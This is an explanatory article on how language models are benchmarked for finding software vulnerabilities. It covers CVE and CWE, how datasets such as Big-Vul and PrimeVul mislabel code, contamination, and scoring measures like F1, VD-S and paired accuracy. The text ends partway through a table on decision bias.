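# Benchmarks of language models for finding software vulnerabilities, and what fine-tuning changes

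## Software vulnerabilities, language models and the tasks they are tested on

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to break its security, such as by reading private data, tampering with it, or knocking a service offline. Programmers find these flaws by reading code and running tools on it. In recent years researchers have also tried using large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They usually show the model a piece of code and ask whether it is vulnerable. Many report that the answers improve after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task.

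### A flaw and its fix

The C function below fetches one element from an array. It simplifies an example in *CWE-129*, an entry in a public classification of programming weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len)
        return array[index];
    return -1;
}
```

The programmer remembered that an index can be too large and forgot that it can be negative. Suppose a caller passes −5. The check succeeds, because −5 is smaller than any length, and C does not check array positions by itself, so the function reads the memory five places before the array begins and hands back whatever sits there. If the index comes from a network message, the sender picks which memory to read. Where the same mistake guards a write, an attacker can corrupt memory and sometimes run code of their own. The fix is one extra condition:

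```c
    if (index >= 0 && index < len)
```

A patch is a code change that removes a flaw, and the code before and after it forms a patched pair. These pairs are useful for testing detectors because the two versions are nearly identical, but only one has the flaw.

In MITRE's own version of the function, the error branch prints `array[index]`. The published correction changes only the `if` line, so the "good code" still reads outside the array whenever the index is out of bounds. Real datasets also contain mislabelled code.

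### CVE and CWE

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, give each vulnerability an identifier and publish a record describing it. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that let attackers run code on other people's servers. The CVE Program's *Terminology* lists "CVE" on its own as ambiguous, because it can mean the identifier, the record, the list or the programme. Researchers mostly use it to mean a single entry, as in "a dataset of 500 CVEs".

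The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, with harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". By this definition, the array function contains a weakness, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on the program around it. If every caller checks the index first, an attacker cannot exploit it.

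The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) classifies the types of mistake that can cause vulnerabilities. One CWE entry can be the root cause of many CVE records, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The types form a hierarchy with four levels, which MITRE calls pillar, class, base and variant, from most to least abstract. For example, out-of-bounds write, described in MITRE's *CWE-787*, is a base weakness. It belongs to CWE-119, a class that covers improper operations on memory buffers generally, and its variants include CWE-121 and CWE-122, which cover overflows in different regions of memory.

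A single bug can also fit several entries. In its notes on the array function, MITRE cites CWE-839 (no check for the minimum), CWE-127 (a read before the start of the buffer) and CWE-129 (a badly validated index). A model that names any one of these has identified the bug correctly, but a test that accepts only one answer would mark the other two wrong.

### Models, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model learns to predict text by adjusting its parameters, which are numerical weights. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, train on text of all kinds, including code. Code-specialised models, such as CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, get much additional training on source code. Companies often release both kinds in one family. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) makes five head-to-head comparisons between the two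 kinds, such as Llama against CodeLlama and Mistral against Codestral. Most of the models it tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Most fine-tuning studies use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger, and findings about one group may not hold for the other.

Zero-shot prompting means asking a model to do a task without giving it worked examples. Sultana and colleagues' detection prompt begins "Determine if the following code snippet has a vulnerability", then gives the code and asks for a yes or no. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Sultana and colleagues used two examples for detection and three for rating severity, one for each level. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

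Fine-tuning changes what a model has learned by continuing its training on labelled examples of one task, here thousands of functions marked vulnerable or safe. Many researchers use LoRA, which needs less computing power because it freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

### What the benchmarks ask for

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Five tasks are common in this field, and the array function can be used as a test item for each.

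| Task | Input | Expected output | For the array function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no detection | A piece of code, usually one function | Vulnerable or safe | Vulnerable |
| Naming the CWE | The code, sometimes with a list of candidate types | One CWE number | CWE-129 |
| Locating the fault | The code | The faulty lines | The `if` line |
| Rating severity | Vulnerable code, sometimes with a description of the flaw | Low, medium or high, or a score from 0 to 10 | Depends on the product that contains it |
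| Writing a fix | Vulnerable code, sometimes with the faulty lines marked | Corrected code | The extra condition |

*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) defines yes/no detection as estimating P(y | X), the probability that a piece of code X has label y, where y is 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Locating the fault requires a label for each line instead. The probability of a full set of line labels is the product of one factor per line. Each factor depends on the code and the labels of earlier lines, so the model can use its decision about line 3 when it labels line 10.

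To name the CWE, a model usually has to pick one type out of many. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) includes a prompt that requests "only one CWE tag in lowercase letters", and the few-shot version supplies a list of the 25 most dangerous types. Some researchers instead ask only whether the code contains a particular CWE named in the prompt. This suits a team that worries about a specific kind of flaw, but a detector built that way may be no use on related kinds.

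Severity ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, for example, scored 10. Sultana and colleagues group the scores into low (below 4), medium (4 to 6.9) and high (7 and above). A model that sees only code may lack the information to predict severity, because the score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw and what they gain, and a single function may show neither.

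Dataset builders can reuse detection data for the fifth task, since a record of a fix already holds the code before and after. A model's fix can work without matching the developer's word for word, so comparing the two texts is a weak check. CVE-Bench, one of the collections in the survey *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025), goes further, with 509 CVEs from 120 open-source projects and a test environment that simulates real repair work.

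### Why yes/no detection dominates

*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) classifies 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025 by task. In 156 of them, the model had to give a yes/no answer on whether code was vulnerable. In 90 it had to identify the type of vulnerability, and in 27 it had to check for one given type. Some studies used more than one of these tasks. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reviews 81 papers on machine-learning detectors from leading software-engineering and security venues. Yes/no tasks were even more common there, with 88% of the papers testing whether a detector could decide if a single function contains a vulnerability. Among papers published in 2024, the share was 95%.

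Yes/no detection is common largely because it is convenient. Kaniewski and colleagues note that a yes/no task makes a model easier to train and deploy. The labels are also easy to produce. A dataset builder can take the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed a known CVE, label the earlier versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable, and label the rest as safe. Identifying the type of vulnerability requires a correct CWE label on every example and enough examples of every type, which are hard to get. Big-Vul, a popular collection of C and C++ functions, has 11,823 vulnerable entries across 91 types. That averages about 130 per type, but vulnerability datasets are rarely balanced, so the rare types have very few.

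A bare label of "vulnerable" doesn't tell a developer the cause or location of the flaw. Risse and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that, for more than 90% of them, nobody could tell whether the function was vulnerable without seeing code elsewhere in the program. One example is the function behind CVE-2021-29599 in TensorFlow Lite, Google's machine-learning library for small devices. It divides by a number that the caller supplies and crashes if that number is zero, but the function's code doesn't show whether a caller can ever supply zero.

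### Tests of security knowledge

Some benchmarks with "cyber" in the name don't test code analysis. CyberMetric, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions about security concepts and standards. A model can do very well on it by remembering what textbooks teach about buffer overflows, yet fail to notice that a real function lacks an `index >= 0` check. Scores on such tests are evidence about recall, so they belong in a separate column from detection scores.

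Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test besides detection and repair. Safe-generation tests have the model write new code, then check whether that code is secure or whether the model refused an unsafe request. Reasoning tests, which include their own benchmark, examine why a model reached its verdict, for example by altering code and asking how the change affects the flaw. They tested eleven models and concluded that the models relied more on pattern matching than on logic.

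### From static analysers to agents

The oldest automated tools are static analysers, which check code against expert-written rules without running it, and dynamic tools such as fuzzers, which feed unusual inputs to a running program and watch for crashes. Static analysers raise many false alarms and need people to write their rules. Neural networks were meant to learn the rules from examples. *LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older neural designs predominated between 2014 and 2020. Devign, a well-known example from 2019, reads a function as a graph, and was published with about 26,000 labelled functions that researchers still use. Models pre-trained on code, such as Microsoft's CodeBERT in 2020, came next. CodeBERT represents code as numbers and does not answer questions in text, so researchers had to add a classifier and fine-tune it to predict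 whether code was vulnerable. Researchers carried this practice over to the larger models that followed.

Chat models made the extra training optional. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, November 2023) compared 16 language models with six deep-learning detectors and static analysers on code from hacking contests and real applications, and several of the language models beat the deep-learning detectors. The number of papers then grew quickly, and nearly half of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed date from 2024. From 2025 research moved towards agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps, for example to search and read files. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), an agent receives a report of a real bug in a complicated system and must produce an input that triggers it. The best combination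 tested, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, solved 58% of the tasks, while open-weight models did poorly. Work on the benchmark also uncovered three real vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

Most fine-tuning research still uses the earlier task, in which a smaller model reads one function and answers yes or no to whether it is vulnerable. The gains on this task look large. Sultana and colleagues report F1 scores of 60% to 64% for Llama and Mistral with prompting alone and 70% to 85% after fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

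Numbers like these may be misleading. Sultana and colleagues left commit messages, the notes in which developers describe a change, out of their prompts but kept them in the fine-tuning data, so the scores for prompted and fine-tuned models may not measure the same task. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts, ignoring the structure of the code, and it scored about as well as state-of-the-art detectors. In *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025), the best recipe for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached an F1 of 0.97 on Big-Vul but only 0.77 on PrimeVul, a newer dataset with more careful labels. It is therefore unclear whether a higher detection score after fine-tuning reflects a better ability to find flaws or familiarity with the dataset.

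## How test code is labelled vulnerable or safe, and how often the label is wrong

A detection score measures how often a model's answers match the labels in a test set, so wrong labels make the score less reliable. Most labels come from a program that applies a rule to thousands of code changes, and people rarely check them function by function. Researchers who checked them found that 8% to 76% of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong, depending on the dataset and how strictly they judged.

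### From a fix to a label

Developers seldom record the moment when a flaw entered their code, but they do record the change that removed it. Dataset builders work backwards from that change. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, describe the steps for a large collection of C and C++ functions:

1. Find commits that fix vulnerabilities. They collected reports from two public trackers of security issues, run by Snyk and Red Hat, and followed the links to the code changes.
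2. Remove commits that introduced a flaw. They dropped links in comments containing phrases such as "first included", and read every commit that changed ten or more functions.
3. Cut the affected files into functions, as they stood before and after the commit.
4. Label the old version of every changed function vulnerable. Label the new versions safe, along with every function in those files that the commit left alone.
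5. Delete exact duplicates.

This gave them 18,945 vulnerable functions from 7,514 commits in 797 projects.

Other datasets differ mainly in how their builders found the commits. Big-Vul and CVEfixes start from CVE records that link to a fix. The Devign team searched commit messages for security keywords, and three security researchers then voted on which commits were real fixes, which took about 600 hours. They released the data for two projects, the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU. Because they voted on commits rather than individual functions, every function that an accepted commit changed still received a "vulnerable" label. Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *MegaVul* by following CVE links to 28 code-hosting sites, compared with two for Big-Vul. They used a better parser, because Big-Vul's simpler tool had cut some functions short and merged others, and they filtered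 out test code and very large commits. They kept the labelling rule in step 4.

### How one commit produces wrong labels

Step 4 assumes that a fix changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a developer repairs the array function from the previous section and tidies a neighbouring function in the same commit:

```diff
 int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
-    if (index < len)
+    if (index >= 0 && index < len)
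         return array[index];
     return -1;
 }

 void print_value(int value) {
-    printf("%d\n",value);
+    printf("%d\n", value);
 }
```

The old versions of both functions are labelled vulnerable, though the only change to `print_value` is one added space. A detector that correctly calls it safe is marked wrong, and a model fine-tuned on this data is trained to call it vulnerable. Chen and colleagues found that whitespace edits like this one accounted for 4% of the DiverseVul labels they sampled and 6% of those from three older datasets.

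A fix can also change several functions. Suppose `read_header` stores a length taken from a network message, and `copy_body` later copies that many bytes into a fixed-size buffer. The developer adds a limit to `read_header` and a second check to `copy_body`. Storing the length is harmless by itself, and copying that many bytes is safe if earlier code has checked the length. Each function is labelled "vulnerable", although the flaw comes from the combination.

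*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines a commit to zstd, Facebook's compression library, that is the listed fix for CVE-2019-11922. The commit changed four functions, and Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable, although the developer only added debug logging to three of them. Zhang and Chen ran the old code with a tool that detects memory errors and triggered a one-byte write past the end of a 192-byte buffer in `ZSTD_buildCTable`. The changed lines in the other three functions ran without a fault. The listed vulnerability type is also doubtful, since the CVE is classed as a race condition (CWE-362) but the fault they triggered was a missing size check.

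Errors in the "safe" labels are harder to find. A function that a fix did not change counts as safe only because nobody has reported a flaw in it. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found a few functions in Big-Vul that were labelled safe in one commit and vulnerable in a later one, because developers had discovered the flaw in between. Comparing labels in this way cannot reveal flaws that are still undiscovered. Since nobody can prove that a function has no flaw, auditors have concentrated on the "vulnerable" labels.

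### Manual audits

Chen and colleagues drew 50 random "vulnerable" functions from DiverseVul and another 50 from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and a similar dataset, CrossVul, combined. For each function they read the code before and after the fix, the CVE description and the developers' discussion. They counted a label as correct only if the flaw lay within that one function. They found that 60% of the DiverseVul labels were correct, compared with 36% in the combined sample. Accuracy was 25% for Big-Vul and 52% for CVEfixes, but judging by the percentages, each of these samples had only about 30 functions, so either figure could be off by 15 points or more.

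Croft and colleagues checked 70 functions per dataset using more lenient criteria. They counted a label as correct if the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability, even if the function only called a vulnerable one, and they counted unclear cases as correct. They found that 54% of the labels they checked in Big-Vul and 80% in Devign were correct.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, then examined 50 Devign functions with three annotators and a strict rule, and accepted the label for only 24%. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. For example, they rejected a QEMU function that only shifts some values, because the denial-of-service flaw behind its label came from repeated calls to a different function. The larger part is a disagreement over facts, since they judged that 58% of the sample had nothing to do with security.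 They suspected that phrases such as "instrument memory management" in commit messages had misled the original annotators.

When a test shows a model one function and asks for a yes or no answer, the strict definition is better, because the model can't be expected to find a flaw outside that function.

Detectors also learn the labelling errors. Croft and colleagues ran LineVul, a detector made by fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter CodeBERT, on the functions they had checked by hand. On Big-Vul, correcting the labels halved its precision (the share of its flags that are right). Nearly half of the Big-Vul functions they checked were mislabelled, so LineVul must have flagged the mislabelled functions about as readily as the truly vulnerable ones.

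### "Top Score on the Wrong Exam"

Risse and colleagues checked whether the labels were right and whether the function alone was enough to tell if it was vulnerable. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul. Working separately, they looked at the fix commit and any CVE report for each function, and limited themselves to 15 minutes per function. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the rest by discussion.

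Reviewers judged 39 of the Big-Vul functions, 47 of the Devign functions and 65 of the DiverseVul functions to be actually vulnerable. In Devign, 54% of the wrong labels came from commits that weren't security fixes. In DiverseVul, 66% came from functions that the developer had changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. For instance, a developer who fixes an overflow by giving a function a buffer-size parameter must also edit every function that calls it.

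That left 151 truly vulnerable functions, and the researchers could not confirm any of them from the function's own code. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, whether the function was vulnerable depended on what another function does. In another 40% to 47%, it depended on the arguments that callers pass in. The researchers also sampled 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them they could invent a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. One of these, `HTTP_Clone` from the web cache Varnish, crashes if a caller passes it a null pointer.

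This is a demanding standard, because a reviewer who read only `get_value` would object to the missing check without knowing whether the callers make it harmless. The result shows that the same missing check can appear in a function labelled vulnerable and in one labelled safe, because of code that the model never sees. A detector that flags every missing check will therefore raise many alarms that count as false. Single functions may still contain useful clues.

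The high published scores must then come partly from something other than finding flaws. Risse and colleagues built a classifier that used only word counts and took 30 minutes to train and test on a laptop. It scored well on the two most popular datasets, with an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, against 0.68. On DiverseVul it reached only 0.11, against 0.48. They conclude that accidental patterns such as word frequencies are the only plausible explanation for the published scores, though they concede that they have not proved that the published detectors rely on them.

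### Duplicates and contamination

A model can answer from memory if a test function also appears in its training data. Copies are common because programmers reuse functions and projects keep several versions of the same file. Ding and colleagues looked for vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in the training set, ignoring differences in spacing. The share with a copy was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. Chen and colleagues had already removed duplicates from DiverseVul, but they compared the raw text, so copies that differed by even one space could remain.

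Duplicates do not always raise scores. Croft and colleagues removed exact and near copies shared between the training and test sets, then measured LineVul with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for right and wrong answers on both vulnerable and safe code. The score fell by 14% on Devign and didn't change on Big-Vul, so something other than copied functions must explain most of the high scores there.

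Splitting a dataset at random leaks information in other ways. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and the rest in the test set. It can also put the fixed version of a function in the training set and the vulnerable version in the test set, so the model trains on code written after the code it is tested on.

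Contamination is the presence of test examples, or their answers, in a model's training data. Dataset builders can remove the copies they create themselves, but they can't control a language model's pretraining data, which may include the test functions because these come from public projects such as Linux. Chen and colleagues noted that the training data of a code-only model may include the test functions but probably not descriptions of their flaws, whereas web text may include blog posts about them. They had no way to measure either effect. Current general-purpose models are trained on both code and text. The only sure way to avoid contamination is to test a model on vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended.

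### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in 2024 to deal with wrong labels, duplicates and random splits together. They merged Big-Vul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. A changed function then had to satisfy one of two rules to count as vulnerable:

- **OneFunc:** it is the only function that the security fix changed.
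- **NVDCheck:** the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated catalogue of CVEs, names the function. It is also enough if the description names the file and the fix changed no other function in it.

If no function in a commit qualifies, the whole commit drops out. The zstd commit fails OneFunc, for example, because it changed four functions. PrimeVul ended up with 6,968 vulnerable functions, far fewer than DiverseVul alone, and 228,800 safe ones. Ding and colleagues audited samples of 50 functions and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. That is close to the 94% they measured for SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset with only 1,606 functions and nine CWE types. But the rules favour flaws that developers can fix in one place, so PrimeVul probably contains too few of the complicated ones.

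To remove duplicates, they deleted all spacing before comparing functions. This also discards edits that change only spacing, like the one to `print_value`. They then sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, keeping functions from the same commit in the same set. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones.

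Finally, they fine-tuned five open code models on Big-Vul and on PrimeVul. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Parameters | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
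| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Training on better data recovered less than a third of the original score, and the 7-billion-parameter models did no better than models a fiftieth of their size. The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from cleaner labels, because PrimeVul also has fewer copies, newer test code and a smaller share of vulnerable functions. A smaller share lowers F1 by itself, so the F1 of 0.77 that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama reached on PrimeVul is comparable with these numbers only if its test had the same share of vulnerable functions.

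Ding and colleagues also proposed a stricter scoring rule, based on how many flaws a detector misses when it has to keep false alarms rare. Researchers still use their dataset, PrimeVul. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) compares detectors that look up known vulnerabilities before they answer, using PrimeVul's 5,480 patched pairs.

### Checking labels by running the code

Manual audits are slow, so most have covered 100 functions or fewer per dataset. Zhang and Chen instead checked every function labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, 35,849 in all, using an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. For each function, the agent rebuilt the old version of the program, or compiled the function with the code it needs, and tried to write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent confirmed a label if the input caused a fault that it could trace to that function. If the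 attack failed, the agent could reject the label only after showing that the disputed line had run, that its tools could have caught the fault, and why the source code rules the flaw out. The audit cost about $60,000.

The agent confirmed 92% of the labels in PrimeVul, 56% in DiverseVul and 40% in Big-Vul. It rejected 1% of PrimeVul's labels, 11% of DiverseVul's and 43% of Big-Vul's, and could not settle the rest. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 581 of these cases without seeing the agent's verdicts, and agreed with at least 90% of the verdicts in every group. On Big-Vul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues about 77% of the time, which is also how often Risse and colleagues agree with Croft and colleagues. In most of the disagreements, the agent had confirmed a function that the human auditors called secure. The agent confirmed a label if it found any real defect in the function,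 even one unrelated to the reported CVE, and it did not have to show that an attacker could reach the defect. Some confirmed labels may therefore describe a weakness that nobody can exploit.

LineVul's precision on Big-Vul fell from 0.91 to 0.47 when measured against the corrected labels, while its recall stayed at about 0.81. This agrees with what Croft and colleagues found on 70 functions. Retraining LineVul on the corrected data raised its F1 from 0.59 to 0.66, still well below the original 0.86. Zhang and Chen ran each training setup only once, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

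They also found that, of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 appear elsewhere with a safe label, mostly in a different dataset. Anyone who merges the datasets to get more training data has to resolve these conflicts.

| Dataset | Functions | Share vulnerable | How the builders labelled | Share of "vulnerable" labels that auditors upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (2019) | 26,037 | 46% | Keyword search for fixes, then a human vote on each commit | Croft and colleagues: 80%; Risse and colleagues: 47%; Ding and colleagues: 24% |
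| Big-Vul (2020) | 264,919 | 4.5% | Fix commits linked from CVE records | Croft and colleagues: 54%; Zhang and Chen: 40%; Risse and colleagues: 39%; Chen and colleagues: 25% |
| CVEfixes (2021), C and C++ part | 168,089 | 5.3% | Fix commits linked from CVE records | Chen and colleagues: 52% |
| DiverseVul (2023) | 330,492 | 5.7% | Fix commits linked from two issue trackers | Risse and colleagues: 65%; Chen and colleagues: 60%; Zhang and Chen: 56% |
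| PrimeVul (2024) | 235,768 | 3.0% | OneFunc and NVDCheck, applied to four merged datasets | Zhang and Chen: 92%; Ding and colleagues: 86% (OneFunc), 92% (NVDCheck) |
| MegaVul (2024) | 339,548 | 5.1% | Fix commits linked from CVE records, on 28 sites | Ni and colleagues report no audit |

The sizes depend on the version. Croft and colleagues, for instance, worked with a copy of Big-Vul that has 188,636 functions.

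### Synthetic test suites

Another way to get correct labels is to write the flaws on purpose. Juliet, a suite made for testing static analysers, consists of small programs generated from templates, each containing a known flaw and a corrected version. Kaniewski and colleagues count 64,099 files in its C and C++ part, covering 118 CWE types, and 28,881 in its Java part. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels among the 70 Juliet functions they checked. Templates can also supply many examples of flaw types that are rare in real datasets. A Juliet test case includes the functions that call the flawed one, so a model that reads the whole case has context that a lone function from Big-Vul lacks.

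That advantage disappears when researchers cut Juliet into single functions. Some test cases use a helper function that is unsafe only when it receives certain values, and the same helper appears in both the flawed and the corrected versions, so a quarter of the functions have an exact copy with the opposite label. Juliet's makers also produced new cases by slightly varying old ones, so 84% of its functions have a near copy with the same label.

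Juliet's code is simple enough for a small model to master. When Croft and colleagues removed the functions with conflicting labels, LineVul reached a near-perfect Matthews correlation of 0.999, though near copies remained in the data. CodeBERT, the model LineVul is built on, reached an F1 of only 0.21 on PrimeVul. Juliet is useful as a minimum test, because a model that fails it probably can't recognise even the textbook form of a flaw. A high score is much weaker evidence of a model's ability, because real vulnerabilities rarely follow a template.

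## How a detector's answers are scored

Even with perfect labels, a detector's score depends on which measure the researchers choose and on how much of the test code is vulnerable. The same detector can have an F1 of 0.84 on one test set and 0.32 on another, even if it catches the same share of vulnerable code and wrongly flags the same share of safe code in both.

### Precision, recall and the mix of test code

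A yes/no test produces four counts. True positives (TP) are vulnerable functions that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are the ones it misses. False positives (FP) are safe functions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are the ones it does not flag. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

Take a detector that finds 80% of vulnerabilities and flags 10% of safe code, and run it on two sets of 1,000 functions.

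| Measure | Formula | 500 vulnerable, 500 safe | 30 vulnerable, 970 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 400 / 500 = 80% | 24 / 30 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 500 = 10% | 97 / 970 = 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 400 / 450 = 89% | 24 / 121 = 20% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 850 / 1,000 = 85% | 897 / 1,000 = 90% |

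Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same because each is measured on only one kind of code, vulnerable or safe. Precision depends on both kinds, so it falls sharply when there are 97 false alarms and only 24 real finds. F1 also falls, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the smaller of the two. Accuracy rises, but a detector that called all 1,000 functions safe would score even higher, at 97%. About 3% of PrimeVul's functions are vulnerable, so the right-hand column is the more realistic one. *SAGA* (2026), which evaluates a static analyser, reports recall and specificity (the share of safe code correctly labelled safe) because neither depends on the proportion of vulnerable code.

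A detector that labels all code "vulnerable" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals p, the share of the test code that is vulnerable. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p). *AEGIS* (2026) points out that on balanced data this detector gets an F1 of 0.67 with a false-positive rate of 100%. When 3% of the code is vulnerable, its F1 is 0.06. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore poor on a balanced test, though it would be impressive on a realistic one.

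Sultana and colleagues balanced their Big-Vul data between vulnerable and non-vulnerable code. Assuming they computed F1 for the vulnerable class, as is usual, labeling every sample vulnerable would score 0.67. With zero-shot prompting, eight of their ten models scored below that. The ten fine-tuned models scored between 0.67 and 0.93, so the weakest only matched this baseline.

Researchers also disagree about whether missed flaws or false alarms matter more. *RealVuln* (2026) argues that F1 puts too little weight on missed flaws, because an attacker needs only one, and prefers F3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. Ding and colleagues worry more about false alarms. Nearly all real code is safe, so a tool with a good F1 can still overwhelm developers with false alarms. On a balanced test, flagging everything earns an F3 of 0.91, higher than the 0.81 earned by the detector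 in the table. Researchers can leave the weighting to readers by publishing both recall and the false-positive rate.

### Misses under a cap on false alarms

Ding and colleagues proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) alongside PrimeVul. It is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its false-positive rate, the share of safe functions it flags, is at most 0.5%. Lower scores are better. Fine-tuned classifiers usually give each function a probability of being vulnerable, and the tester chooses the cut-off above which a function is flagged. To compute VD-S, the tester raises the cut-off until the false-positive rate is within the limit, then calculates the share of vulnerable functions below the cut-off. On PrimeVul's test set, the limit allows 126 false alarms.

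CodeBERT, fine-tuned and tested on Big-Vul, had an accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 0.63. Its VD-S was 82%, meaning that it missed 82% of the vulnerabilities when false alarms were capped at a low rate. Models can also rank differently by VD-S than by F1. On Big-Vul, StarCoder2 had a slightly higher F1 than CodeGen2.5, but it missed 69% of the vulnerabilities under the cap, compared with 62% for CodeGen2.5.

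The 0.5% limit is a choice, and Ding and colleagues accept that the tolerable false-positive rate varies by setting. Even this limit can allow more false alarms than correct detections. After training on PrimeVul, CodeBERT had a VD-S of 89%, so it would find about 78 of the 695 vulnerable functions while raising up to 126 false alarms. VD-S also requires a probability for each answer. If a chat model replies only "yes" or "no", testers can't adjust the cut-off unless they can read the probability behind each reply.

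### Scoring patched pairs

A detector can do well on a mixed test by learning what risky code tends to look like. Patched pairs make this harder. Ding and colleagues kept only pairs that share at least 80% of their text. Each pair has four possible outcomes. The last column shows how OpenAI's GPT-4 did on 564 pairs in Ding and colleagues' 2024 test, when prompted to reason step by step.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Coin flip | Always "vulnerable" | GPT-4 |
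|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (P-C) | Flagged | Cleared | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| Both vulnerable (P-V) | Flagged | Flagged | 25% | 100% | 54% |
| Both safe (P-B) | Cleared | Cleared | 25% | 0% | 24% |
| Reversed (P-R) | Cleared | Flagged | 25% | 0% | 8% |

Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in the top row. Flipping a coin for each answer gives 50% ordinary accuracy and 25% paired accuracy, because both answers in a pair must be right. Always giving the same answer also gives 50% ordinary accuracy, but 0% paired accuracy.

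Ding and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's 13% that it was no better than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair because coin flips for the two versions would be independent, whereas a model that reads two nearly identical functions tends to give the same answer twice, as GPT-4 did on 79% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, it labeled both versions correctly 73 times and had them backwards 47 times, a small edge that guessing would not be expected to produce.

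*AEGIS* reports this edge as VP-S, the share of pairs a model gets right (P-C) minus the share it gets reversed (P-R). VP-S is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, averages zero for random guessing, and is about 5 points for GPT-4. It is ordinary accuracy on a different scale. Recall is P-C + P-V, where P-V is the share of pairs in which the model calls both versions vulnerable, and the false-positive rate on fixed code is P-V + P-R. Their difference is P-C − P-R, so ordinary accuracy is (1 + VP-S) / 2, or 52% for GPT-4. Paired accuracy adds information by showing how often a model tells the two versions apart, but a reader also needs the reversed share to judge whether it does so in the right direction.

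### Decision bias

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in opposite ways. Decision bias measures the direction:

decision bias = TP / (TP + FN) − TN / (TN + FP)

The Directional Failure Index is a model's accuracy on vulnerable code minus its accuracy on safe code. It runs from +100 points for a model that flags everything to −100 for one that clears everything. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) introduced it in *Calibration Without Comprehension* and measured it on pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel. They asked each question with and without a hint naming the CWE to look for, and averaged the results.

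| Model | Right on vulnerable code | Right on fixed code | Accuracy | Decision bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 97.4% | 2.6% | 50.0% | +94.8 |
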